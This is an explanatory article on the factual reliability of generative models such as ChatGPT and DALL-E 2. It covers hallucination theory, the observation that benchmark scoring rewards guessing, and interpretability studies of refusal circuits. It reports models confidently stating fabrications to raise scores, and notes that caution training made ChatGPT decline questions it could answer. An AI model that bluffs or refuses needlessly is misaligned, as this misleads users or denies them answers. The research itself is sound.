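# Factual correctness and trustworthiness of ChatGPT, DALL-E 2 and other models that generate from a prompt

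## What these models do and why their output is hard to check

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. DALL-E 2, which OpenAI had presented that April, turned written captions into pictures. A user of either typed a request in ordinary words, called the prompt, and got back a new text or image. The many products that followed work in the same general way. All of them can be called prompt-conditioned models, meaning models that sample a text, an image or some other output from a probability distribution that depends on the user's request. An output can fit this definition without being true or showing what the user asked for, and researchers have not settled on one way to check for either.

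### From a prompt to a text or a picture

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, generates text as a series of tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as a loop. The model takes the prompt and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the system uses these probabilities to select one token. The system then adds that token to the prompt and repeats the process until the answer ends. Chatbots normally select tokens partly at random, so two runs on the same prompt may differ at an early token and produce very different answers.

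Two rounds of training shape the probabilities. Pretraining fits the model to a large body of text, so that its probabilities come to match how people continue sentences. Post-training then adjusts its behaviour with examples, ratings and rewards. OpenAI (2022) described this second round in its launch post for ChatGPT. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. They also ranked alternative replies by quality, and OpenAI used the rankings to build a reward model, a second model that scores any reply. Reinforcement learning then made high-scoring replies more probable.

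This training favors truth only indirectly. True sentences are often likely ones, and raters tend to prefer them when they can tell they are true. But *On the Challenges and Opportunities in Generative AI* (2024) points out that next-token prediction measures how plausible a string is as language, while people have come to expect ChatGPT to answer all kinds of questions correctly. The rewards did not solve this problem, because OpenAI had no "source of truth" to base them on. The sample conversations created another problem. The best answer depends on what the model has learned, but trainers write what they themselves know. A trainer who puts an obscure date into a sample answer therefore trains the model to supply obscure dates in general, including ones it has no information about.

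DALL-E 2 worked differently, in stages. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, built it around CLIP, an earlier model that converts both captions and pictures into lists of numbers, called embeddings, in such a way that a caption and a picture that belong together get similar lists. CLIP first converts the user's caption into a text embedding. A second model, the prior, then predicts an image embedding, which is roughly a guess at the numbers a fitting picture would have. The third component, the decoder, is a diffusion model: it starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step, guided by the image embedding, until a picture is left. With *x* for the picture, *y* for the caption and *z* for the image embedding, the whole arrangement is

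P(*x* | *y*) = P(*x* | *z*, *y*) · P(*z* | *y*).

The first factor is the decoder and the second is the prior. Both are probability distributions, so one caption can lead to many embeddings, and each embedding can lead to many pictures. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, puts the training data at roughly 650 million image-caption pairs.

The way DALL-E 2 enlarges its pictures directly affects their accuracy. Its decoder produces a picture only 64 pixels wide and 64 high, which two further diffusion models enlarge, first to 256 by 256 and then to 1,024 by 1,024. Ramesh and colleagues found no benefit in giving these two models the caption, so they left it out. The models therefore turn about four thousand pixels into about a million from the small picture alone, and the fine detail they add is whatever usually goes with such a picture.

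### How the problem looked when the products were new

In its launch post for ChatGPT, OpenAI listed "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" first among the model's limitations. OpenAI also warned that ChatGPT might claim not to know an answer and then give it correctly when the question was slightly reworded, and that training it to be more cautious made it decline questions it could have answered.

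A few months later, Cao, Li and colleagues (2023) discussed the factuality of both text and pictures in *A Comprehensive Survey of AI-Generated Content (AIGC)*. For text, they cited a test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, in which ChatGPT produced false narratives for 80 of 100 known false claims. For pictures, they cited Stable Diffusion, a rival of DALL-E 2, which had trouble drawing hands with the right number of fingers. These are different kinds of failure, and the NewsGuard figure measures only how readily ChatGPT writes up a known falsehood when prompted with one, not how often it errs when someone asks an honest question. The survey also mentioned Galactica, a language model for scientific work, whose public demonstration ended after three days because of criticism that it presented biased and incorrect results in an authoritative tone. Cao and colleagues wanted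 models to supply confidence scores, reasoning and sources along with their results in medicine, finance and other fields where mistakes can have serious consequences.

Later products have supplied some of this. They get sources through retrieval, which means fetching documents, usually by web search, for the model to use in its answer. According to OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, the search tools are on by default for all of ChatGPT's models. Many models now also reason, meaning they generate intermediate steps before the final answer.

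OpenAI also built image generation into ChatGPT. Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text* dates that change to a little over a year before the release of Images 2.0 in April 2026. The new version had a "thinking" mode that could search the web and work through a request before drawing, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). OpenAI released Images 2.5 in September and published *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) on 4 November, by which time people were making four billion images a week with the company's products.

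Models that retrieve web pages can still make things up, and retrieval introduces other errors. An answer can accurately repeat a page that is wrong, or cite a page that does not support the claim. OpenAI still lists invented quotations, studies and references among ChatGPT's possible errors and advises users to open the links.

### Five properties that come apart

People who ask whether a model's output is "any good" or "reliable" may mean several things. Quality is how well made the output is as a piece of writing or a picture. Factual correctness is whether what the output asserts or depicts matches the world. Faithfulness is whether the output matches the prompt or source the model received, whether or not that source is true. Authenticity is whether content is what somebody presents it as, for example a real photograph of a real event.

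Trustworthiness describes a system more than a single output. A system is trustworthy for some purpose if people have good reason to rely on it for that purpose. In *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025) divide trustworthiness into truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and other dimensions. They also found that companies and governments define the word in different and sometimes conflicting ways. A single trust score therefore depends heavily on how its makers weight these dimensions, and Huang and colleagues warn that a high score on their own test does not make a model reliable in every context.

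A high-quality text can be false. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and gave the year as 2002. The title is plausible for a dissertation in that field, but both the title and the year are wrong. The other two chatbots gave different titles that were also fluent and wrong.

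With images, the more common distinction is between quality and faithfulness to the prompt. Given the caption "a red cube on top of a blue cube", DALL-E 2 could draw cubes well enough but had difficulty giving each one the right colour. Ramesh and colleagues suspect this is because the CLIP embedding does not explicitly tie attributes to objects. The system also struggled to produce coherent text when asked for a sign with the words "deep learning". The same researchers had people compare their system with GLIDE, an earlier image model from OpenAI, and the result depended on which property people were asked to judge. Their system won 48.9% of the comparisons for photorealism, 45.3% for match to the caption and 70.5% for variety, each with a margin of error of about three points.

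Faithfulness and factual correctness can conflict. OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT shows two models' replies to a request to tell about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. The request contains a false premise, an untrue assumption built into the user's question. InstructGPT, an older, related model, described a happy visit, which is faithful to the prompt but false. ChatGPT replied that Columbus died in 1506, then offered to imagine the visit anyway. The same conflict arises when a model summarizes an article that contains a mistake, since the most faithful summary repeats the mistake.

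Factual correctness matters when a picture is supposed to show how something is, as with a diagram of the heart or a street in a named city. For many other pictures it hardly matters. Nobody who asks for a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square, one of DALL-E 2's showpieces, is misinformed by getting one. Authenticity also depends on how a picture is presented. A generated image of Times Square may look just like the "high quality photo" a user requested, but it becomes deceptive when someone passes it off as a real photograph. Ramesh and colleagues foresaw this in 2022 and noted that people also mistake authentic images for generated ones. Marks that record an image's origin are one response.

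### Words for errors and for doubt

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement or detail produced by a model. The same process produces true and false sentences, so the word is misleading in suggesting a disturbance of perception. Following earlier work, Kalai and colleagues distinguish hallucinations that contradict the prompt from those that contradict the training data or the outside world, as the dissertation titles do. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, produced the first kind when asked to count the Ds in the word DEEPSEEK. It answered 2 or 3 in all ten independent trials, although the prompt shows that there is one. A checker needs only the prompt to catch the first kind, but needs outside knowledge to catch the second.

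A fabrication is a hallucination that invents something, such as a court case, a quotation or a paper. The dissertation titles are fabrications. A wrong birthday for a real person is a hallucination but not a fabrication, because it misdates a real event. Fabrications are in one way easier to check than other hallucinations, because someone can search a library catalogue or court register and find that the thing is missing.

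A model abstains when it declines to answer or gives a reply that amounts to "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues note that a model that always abstains makes no errors, though such a model would be useless. A low error rate therefore means little unless the share of questions the model answered is also reported.

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 80% confidence to each of a thousand answers, about eight hundred are correct. A well-calibrated model can still be wrong nearly all the time, as when it guesses strangers' birthdays and gives each guess a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Confidence here means a numerical probability, which readers can't reliably judge from a chatbot's assured tone. OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT may express high confidence in incorrect answers.

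### What stands in the way of validation

Most older language systems were built for one task. Huang and colleagues contrast today's models with BERT, a 2018 model that developers adapted to defined tasks such as sorting texts into categories. For such a task, a tester can collect typical inputs, write down the right label for each and count how many the model gets right. A chatbot accepts any prompt, so no list of test questions can represent everything it might be asked. A good result on school mathematics, for example, is weak evidence that its answers about drug doses are correct.

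How hard it is to check a model's output depends on the field, as the three fields that Ermilova and colleagues used show. A tester can check a program in BF, a bare-bones programming language, mechanically by running it and seeing whether it does what the prompt asked. In mathematics, a problem can have several valid solutions, so comparing an answer with a single model answer may mark correct work as wrong. In medicine, the right answer can depend on the circumstances of the case, and accepted treatment changes as evidence accumulates. Outside such fields, there is often no reference answer, because the subject is too obscure for anyone to have documented it well or because the user wanted advice, a plan or a poem.

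When researchers have no reference answer, they often use a model judge, an AI model that grades another model's output. The judge can also be wrong, perhaps on the same questions. Ermilova and colleagues instead build their measure with a larger "expert" model, counting a token from the smaller model as correct if the expert produced the same token at the same position. Under this rule, two true answers in different words would disagree almost from the start, and two models with a shared misconception would agree. The researchers say that the expert does not define absolute truth, and they treat the score as one signal of reliability to combine with others. The score measures how typical an answer is, which is useful to know but falls well short of checking whether the answer is correct.

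A model can also give different answers to the same prompt by chance. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. A tester who asks once sees only one of the possible answers, and the next user may see another. Disagreement between answers is a useful warning sign, but agreement is much weaker evidence that they are correct, as the ten wrong counts of the letter D show.

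A model's error rate depends on whether errors are counted per claim or per answer. If an answer makes 20 separate claims, each with a 99% chance of being true, and the errors are independent (a simplifying assumption), the chance that the whole answer is free of error is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. A model that produces such answers gets 1% of its claims wrong, but about 18% of its answers contain an error. Kalai and colleagues count per answer, so a single falsehood makes the whole output an error. Both conventions are defensible, so readers need to know which one a published error rate uses before they can interpret it.

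Finally, both the world and the models change. A model's training data end at some date, and what was true then may be false now. With retrieval, the answer also depends on what is on the web that day, so it can change even if the model does not. Models are also introduced and withdrawn quickly. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a page for programmers who build on the company's models, promises at least six months' notice before OpenAI withdraws a generally available model, three months for specialised variants, and possibly as little as two weeks for previews. OpenAI removed DALL-E 2 from its service for programmers on 12 May 2026, and ChatGPT was due to drop its DALL-E tool at the end of August, according to Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images*.

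The notice periods cover the removal of models that programmers call by name, but not smaller changes to a consumer chatbot. A new search component or rewritten background instructions can alter the chatbot's answers while its displayed name stays the same. Huang and colleagues conclude that fixed tests, however large, cannot sustain trust over time, and they built a test that keeps generating new cases. The changing questions make scores harder to compare from year to year.

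### What 300 clean answers show

Suppose an auditor draws 300 questions at random from those that visitors asked a library's chatbot last month, puts each to the chatbot once, and finds no errors in the answers. The chatbot's error rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the probability that all 300 answers are correct is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At *p* = 1%, this is about 0.05. A chatbot with a higher error rate would pass the audit less than one time in twenty, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on the error rate. A shortcut for finding this bound is to divide three by the number of error-free answers, which here gives 3/300, or 1%.

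The bound still leaves room for many errors. A chatbot that errs once in 200 answers would pass the audit about 22% of the time. To lower the bound from 1% to 0.1%, the auditor needs about 3,000 answers without an error. If even 1% of the four billion images that people make each week with OpenAI's products had a serious fault, that would be 40 million faulty images a week.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor catches every error. If the auditor misses half of them, the true rate could be as high as 2%. The result applies only to questions from the same pool, so it may not hold next month if visitors start asking about tax law, or at a hospital that installs the same chatbot.

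An audit's result also holds only for the version tested. A seven-month audit of Images 2.0 that began on the day of its release in April 2026 would have come out in late November, after both Images 2.5 and Images 2.6.

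## What theory says about why models state falsehoods

The most developed explanation of why models state falsehoods comes from Kalai and colleagues, whose birthday and dissertation examples appeared above. They prove that pretraining leads to errors even when every training document is true. They argue that post-training could in principle remove these errors, but that models keep guessing because the tests developers use to compare them reward it.

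### Producing a valid answer and recognising one

The theorem connects producing a valid answer with recognising one. In the recognition task, which Kalai and colleagues call the Is-It-Valid problem, a classifier receives a prompt and a response and must label the response as valid or as an error. Half of the cases are valid responses, drawn as they occur in the training data, and half are errors picked at random. For example, the classifier should label "There are 2 D's in LADDER" as valid and "There are 3 L's in SPELL" as an error.

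Any language model can do this job, because it assigns a probability to every response. It only needs a threshold: responses with a higher probability count as valid and the rest as errors. Kalai and colleagues set the threshold at one divided by the number of wrong responses a prompt allows, taking the smallest such number if prompts differ. A request for a birthday allows 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. They then prove that

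err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − max|V_c| / min|E_c| − δ.

Here err is the model's error rate, the probability that it responds to a randomly drawn prompt with a plausible falsehood. The term err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid cases that the same model gets wrong when it serves as the classifier. For a prompt c, V_c is the set of valid responses, which includes "I don't know", and E_c is the set of plausible but wrong ones. The fraction divides the largest number of valid responses that any prompt has by the smallest number of wrong ones, so it is tiny when every prompt has many plausible wrong responses. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all the responses above the threshold and the share of the training distribution that those responses make up.

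Suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, while the texts it is meant to imitate always give the true date. Each date gets 1/365, which is just under the threshold, so the classifier labels every date an error. It is right about the 364 wrong dates, but the true date makes up half of the test cases, so err_iiv is 1/2. No response lies above the threshold, so δ is zero. With two valid responses, the true date and "I don't know", the bound is 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%, so the bound is nearly exact here.

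The factor of 2 comes from treating the two kinds of misclassification separately. A wrong date above the threshold appears in the test with probability 1/728, but the model produces it with probability greater than 1/364, more than twice as high. Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are valid responses that it labels as errors. The model's total probability below the threshold is within δ of the training distribution's total there. Valid responses can account for very little of the model's total, at most 1/364 each, so errors must make up the rest.

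The proof does not depend on the model's architecture or on its producing text one token at a time. It assumes error-free training data, which makes it conservative, because real training data contain falsehoods that a model can repeat.

### Why pretraining leaves δ small

Some models never err, and the bound allows for them because it depends on δ. For example, a model that replies "I don't know" to every request for a birthday puts all its probability on a response that never appears in the training texts in the example above, so its δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero.

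Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining pushes δ towards zero. Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log *p̂* over the training examples, where *p̂* is the probability the model gives to an example. Suppose the responses above the threshold make up 70% of the training distribution, but the model gives them only 60%. Multiplying their probabilities by a factor slightly above 1, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1, would lower the loss. At a factor of 1, the slope of the loss with respect to the factor is 0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10, and δ is the size of this slope. Training can reduce the loss by closing the gap, so δ is about zero at a local minimum, provided the model is flexible enough to make this sort of adjustment.

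The empirical evidence for this step is decent but indirect. OpenAI's plots for its 2023 model GPT-4 show that the pretrained version's confidence closely tracked its accuracy on a multiple-choice exam, and that reinforcement learning made the match worse. But Kalai and Vempala (2023), discussing the same plots in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, acknowledge that choosing among four options differs from generating statements freely.

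### Facts that appear only once

The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern, which Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary. A model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's birthdays the way it can learn spelling from other words. Estimating how often a model will err on arbitrary facts requires knowing how often it will encounter one that was missing from its training data.

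Alan Turing devised a method for estimating this, and I. J. Good published it in 1953 in a paper on species. If a naturalist nets 1,000 moths and 50 of them belong to species caught only once, the Good–Turing estimate is that the next moth has a 5% chance (50 in 1,000) of belonging to a species not yet in the collection. A species caught once could easily have been missed, so the number of such species helps indicate how many others are still missing.

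Kalai and Vempala brought this estimate to language models. They call a fact that occurs exactly once in the training data a monofact, and showed that a calibrated model's hallucination rate on arbitrary facts is at least roughly the monofacts' share of the data. Their model had no prompts and no way to abstain. The 2025 theorem adds both and uses the term singleton for a prompt that the training data answer exactly once. With N training examples and a singleton rate sr, which is the number of singletons divided by N, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

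err ≥ sr − 2 / min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ.

The singleton rate is a share of examples, not people. If eight of ten texts give Einstein's birthday and the other two each give the birthday of a person mentioned nowhere else, the singleton rate is 20%, even though two of the three people are singletons.

Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds only for very large collections of facts, because the full formula gives a lower minimum. With 364 wrong dates, the second term subtracts about half a percentage point. The third term, an allowance for luck in the sampling, subtracts 11.8 points at 1 million examples, which leaves a bound of about 7.7% minus δ. At 100 million examples the allowance shrinks to 1.5 points and the bound rises to about 18% minus δ. Below roughly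 325,000 examples the bound is negative, so the theorem doesn't rule out any error rate.

At that scale, though, the bound is close to the best possible. Kalai and colleagues also prove that an efficient algorithm can produce a perfectly calibrated model with an error rate barely above the singleton rate. In the birthday example with 100 million examples, that error rate would be at most about 20.1%.

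Nobody in this literature has measured how common singletons are in the training data of a commercial model. Kalai and Vempala guess that half of all posts about who ate what for lunch might be one of a kind. They expected the titles of books and articles to appear many times, since authors and publishers advertise them. On this reasoning, models have no statistical need to invent references, yet invented references have been among their best-known failures. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which *Nature* published in April 2026 as a revision of the 2025 paper, suggests that this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. That is a reasonable guess, and it means that a low singleton rate does not guarantee a low error rate, because the theorem gives a minimum for only one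 cause of error.

Another cause is a poor model, and the first bound applies here even without singletons. Trigram models, dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the previous two. Such a model can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in the same two words. It has to complete both in the same way, so it chooses wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time. Kalai and colleagues explain DeepSeek-V3's miscounting of the Ds in DEEPSEEK along similar lines. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and counted correctly. A better model can eliminate errors of this sort, but reasoning can't recover a birthday that was never in the training data.

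The original bound has also drawn the objection that one of its error terms grows with the size of the training corpus, so the bound becomes vacuous with enough documents (*Innovation*, 2026). This does not mean that a big enough corpus would cure hallucination. *Innovation* separates whether a calibrated model must hallucinate at all from how often it does, and gives a stronger result on the first question. The error terms in the 2025 theorem also do not grow with corpus size. A larger corpus could still help by repeating facts that previously appeared only once, but Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data a constant fraction of items appears exactly once however large the collection gets.

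### Testing the singleton prediction

Miao and Kearns (2025) ran the main experimental test in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each model trained on 10,000 film records, which listed actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year, and then generated 10,000 new ones. The researchers changed how often records repeated to move the monofact rate from 0 to 100%. The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with it, from about 0 to about 50%.

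Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small transformers, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies with seven attributes each. Models trained on data with fewer monofacts again hallucinated less. In the theory, the lower bound on hallucination falls as miscalibration rises, so they also tried increasing miscalibration on purpose. In the last stage of training the smaller T5 model, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times, which made the model overconfident about those biographies. Hallucination fell by about 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly the same. With GPT-2, the same late repetition increased hallucination, and only repetition at the start of training reduced it, by 8 to 10%.

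These results support the direction of the prediction much more than its size. Miao and Kearns say they treat the formula as a guide and do not check it strictly. A hallucination rate of 50% where every fact is a monofact is compatible with the bound only if miscalibration makes up the other half, and miscalibration did rise with the monofact rate in their data. Repeating records also leaves a model with fewer different facts to learn, so the experiments can't fully separate the effect of singletons from the effect of repetition in general. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on made-up biographies also differs greatly from pretraining a current chatbot. The study appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in February 2026, and Kalai and Vempala reviewed it.

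Developers routinely remove duplicates from training data, partly so that models generalise better, but this may turn repeated facts into singletons. Miao and Kearns suggest deliberately repeating a few examples, though they warn that a model might then bring up the repeated facts where they don't belong.

### Why guessing survives post-training

Pretraining is only the first round of training, and the theorem does not rule out teaching the model to abstain in a second round. Kalai and colleagues also argue that this has worked less well than it might because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right then has a higher expected score than abstaining, as in an exam without negative marking. The same is true for a model with web search whenever the search fails to find the answer.

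"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The nine include GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, and SWE-bench, where a model has to repair real software. The exception is WildBench, in which a model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even on that scale, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair answer with some hallucinations gets 5 or 6. The sample is small, and other tests do penalise wrong answers, but the ten include some of the benchmarks that developers quoted most often in 2025.

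Kalai and colleagues would change the scoring of tests that are already influential by adding a confidence target to each question, because they doubt that another hallucination test would help much. The instructions would be to answer only if more than *t* confident, since a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. Some school and university entrance exams have used similar scoring.

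Suppose a model is 60% sure of an answer. Under right-or-wrong grading, answering earns 0.6 points on average and abstaining earns 0, so the model should answer. With a target of *t* = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3. The expected score for answering is then 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. The September 2025 preprint mistakenly gives the penalty for this target as 2. A penalty of 2 would lower the break-even point to two-thirds, so a model that was 70% sure would gain by answering.

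The *Nature* version uses the correct value and adds experiments on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. In one, Kalai and colleagues compared two of OpenAI's smaller models. The older one, o4-mini, answered nearly every question and got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2% of the questions, and got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. o4-mini was more accurate, but it gave more than three times as many false answers. When the researchers told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%, but its error rate rose to 76.7%. Fewer than one in ten of its extra answers was correct, so abstaining had mostly been sensible.

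A second experiment tested a safeguard on four larger models. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether the two answers agreed. If they did, it kept the first answer, and if not, it abstained. The table gives the average score per question, first under ordinary grading and then under a rule, stated in the prompt, that in effect deducts a point for each error.

| Model | Ordinary grading, no safeguard | Ordinary grading, safeguard | Stated penalty, no safeguard | Stated penalty, safeguard |
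|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard lowers every model's score under ordinary grading but raises it under the stated penalty. The models abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by never answering.

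The experiments are good evidence that the choice of scoring rule decides which model looks best. They do not test the causal claim that hallucination persists because developers pursue leaderboard scores. Testing that would require training similar models under the two rules and comparing how often they make things up in ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so the old tests, which don't state one either, are closer to real use.

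### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make a much stronger claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They define a formal world with a computable ground truth, a function that gives the correct output for every input. A model hallucinates whenever its output differs from this function's. They show that no language model can learn all computable functions, so any model that people use as a general problem solver will sometimes hallucinate.

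Proofs that every model must make errors usually rest on a diagonal argument. If all possible models are numbered, one can define a ground truth that differs from the first model's answer on the first question, the second model's answer on the second question, and so on. Every model then gets at least one question wrong, whatever its training data and design. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, concludes that models can't eliminate their hallucinations by reasoning and need outside help such as retrieval or human checks. The advice may be sound, but it doesn't quite follow from the theorem, because a model combined with a fixed database is also a computable system, so there is a ground truth on which it errs too.

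Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can abstain. Their counterexample is a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and it never makes anything up because it answers "I don't know" to anything it can't look up or calculate. In their view, errors are inevitable only for pretrained models that remain calibrated. Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, said in a talk that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

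The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they define failure differently. Xu and colleagues count "I don't know" as a failure whenever the ground truth contains an answer, while Kalai and colleagues count it as valid. No system can answer every question correctly, but one can still avoid stating falsehoods by saying "I don't know".

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that the unavoidable errors can be made negligibly rare. A diagonal argument proves that a model must fail on some inputs, but those might be inputs that nobody ever types. The inevitability theorem therefore can't explain why chatbots get ordinary questions wrong as often as they do. The singleton theorem is more useful for that, because it at least gives an error rate.

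### The price of never being wrong

The database-and-calculator system avoids errors because it can do very little. In a separate line of theory, researchers study whether this trade-off is general. This work began in 2024, when Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan studied a game called language generation in the limit. An adversary chooses a language, here meaning a set of strings, from a known collection and reveals its strings one by one. The generator must eventually produce only new strings that belong to the language. Identifying the language exactly is often impossible, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generating valid strings is possible in general.

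Their algorithm sacrifices breadth, the ability to produce the full range of valid strings, to achieve this. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) describes the algorithm as starting with a wide range that includes invalid strings, then giving up range to become valid as it sees more examples. Suppose that the hidden set contains all the multiples of some number, and that the examples so far are 4, 8 and 16. Producing only multiples of 4 is safe whether the number is 1, 2 or 4, but if it is 2, the generator misses 6 and 10. Producing all even numbers would cover those, but some of the output would be invalid if the number is 4. In this case, further examples would soon reveal the number. For many richer collections, further examples never resolve the uncertainty, and any generator that goes beyond its training data either produces invalid strings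 or fails to cover the valid ones.

Later papers study cases between the extremes. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that each increase in the permitted rate of hallucination makes it possible to generate some new collections of languages. At the far extreme, there is a collection for which an adversary can keep any algorithm from ever producing a correct string. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) adds a requirement that the generator cover new strings promptly. It concludes that some hallucination makes breadth possible, and that one can minimise it but not eliminate it.

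This work concerns worst cases, in which an adversary may reveal examples in the least helpful order. Real users and corpora are not adversaries of that kind. The work still clarifies a drawback of abstention, since a chatbot that answers only when it has good evidence will also withhold some true answers.

### What the theory leaves out

The proofs assume one question with one answer, worded in one way. Kalai and colleagues count errors per answer, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is invented throughout, though they agree that it would be natural to consider degrees of hallucination. The framework also doesn't account for the consequences of an error. In the 2026 version, they observe that making up the meaning of an acronym matters less than making up the maximum load of a lift.

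Answers can also be something other than correct, wrong or "I don't know". A person unsure of a date may say "sometime in autumn", ask what the question is for, or leave the date out. Some errors also depend on what the user meant. If someone asks about phones, means landlines and gets an answer about mobiles, the mistake is not visible in the prompt or the response, so the theory does not account for it.

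The theory applies least well to images. Kalai and colleagues note that their analysis covers any model that learns a probability distribution, and that tokens can represent pictures as well as sentences. But their reason for expecting a small δ relies on the cross-entropy loss, and the decoder of DALL-E 2 learns by removing noise, so that reasoning does not directly apply to it. The bound also requires a clear line between valid outputs and errors. A birthday has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, but for a picture of a street in Lisbon it is hard to say how many wrong pictures there are, or how wrong a balcony has to be for the picture to count as an error.

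## Experiments on where errors come from inside a model

The statistical account explains why a pretrained model must get some arbitrary facts wrong, but not how the network computes its probabilities. Researchers with a copy of a network can study this directly because they can read every number it computes. They can also change some of those numbers and rerun the same prompt, or train copies of the model on different data and compare the errors.

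### Known names and the default to decline

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a study of the circuits inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's smaller models. They broke the network's activity down into features, which are patterns that tend to appear with a recognisable concept, such as a sport or an unfamiliar name. They then estimated how strongly each feature promotes or suppresses the others.

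In one test, the researchers gave the model the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", which used an unknown name, and it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked it the same question in chat, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. In chat, a group of features that the researchers labelled "can't answer" appears to switch on for any question, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it, so the model declines by default. For Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppressed this group, and the model replied "Basketball".

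The researchers checked this account by changing the features. When they switched on the known-answer features during the Batkin question, the "can't answer" features weakened and the model named a sport more or less at random, such as chess. When they suppressed the known-answer features during the Jordan question, the model sometimes replied with a word like "Hypothetical". However, activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make it decline the Jordan question. In most of the interventions, the researchers had to push features far beyond their usual levels, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

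The same circuit seems to cause at least one error that the researchers did not induce. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. The known-name features were weakly active, and the model declined to answer once the researchers suppressed them strongly enough. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model declined without intervention, but it invented a paper when the researchers switched on the known-answer features. The model appears to respond to how familiar the name is, which is a poor guide to whether it has the fact the user wants.

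Work on other models supports the idea of a recognition step. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found directions in a network's activity that separate names it can recall facts about from names it can't. Pushing the activity along these directions made the model refuse questions about known names or invent details about unknown ones. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, used a curated set of 200 people and things to look for single neurons that respond to only one of them. They found such neurons mostly in the early layers, and suppressing one made the model forget facts about the matching person or thing. None of these studies estimates what share of a chatbot's errors begins with a misjudged name.

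### Fine-tuning on facts new to the model

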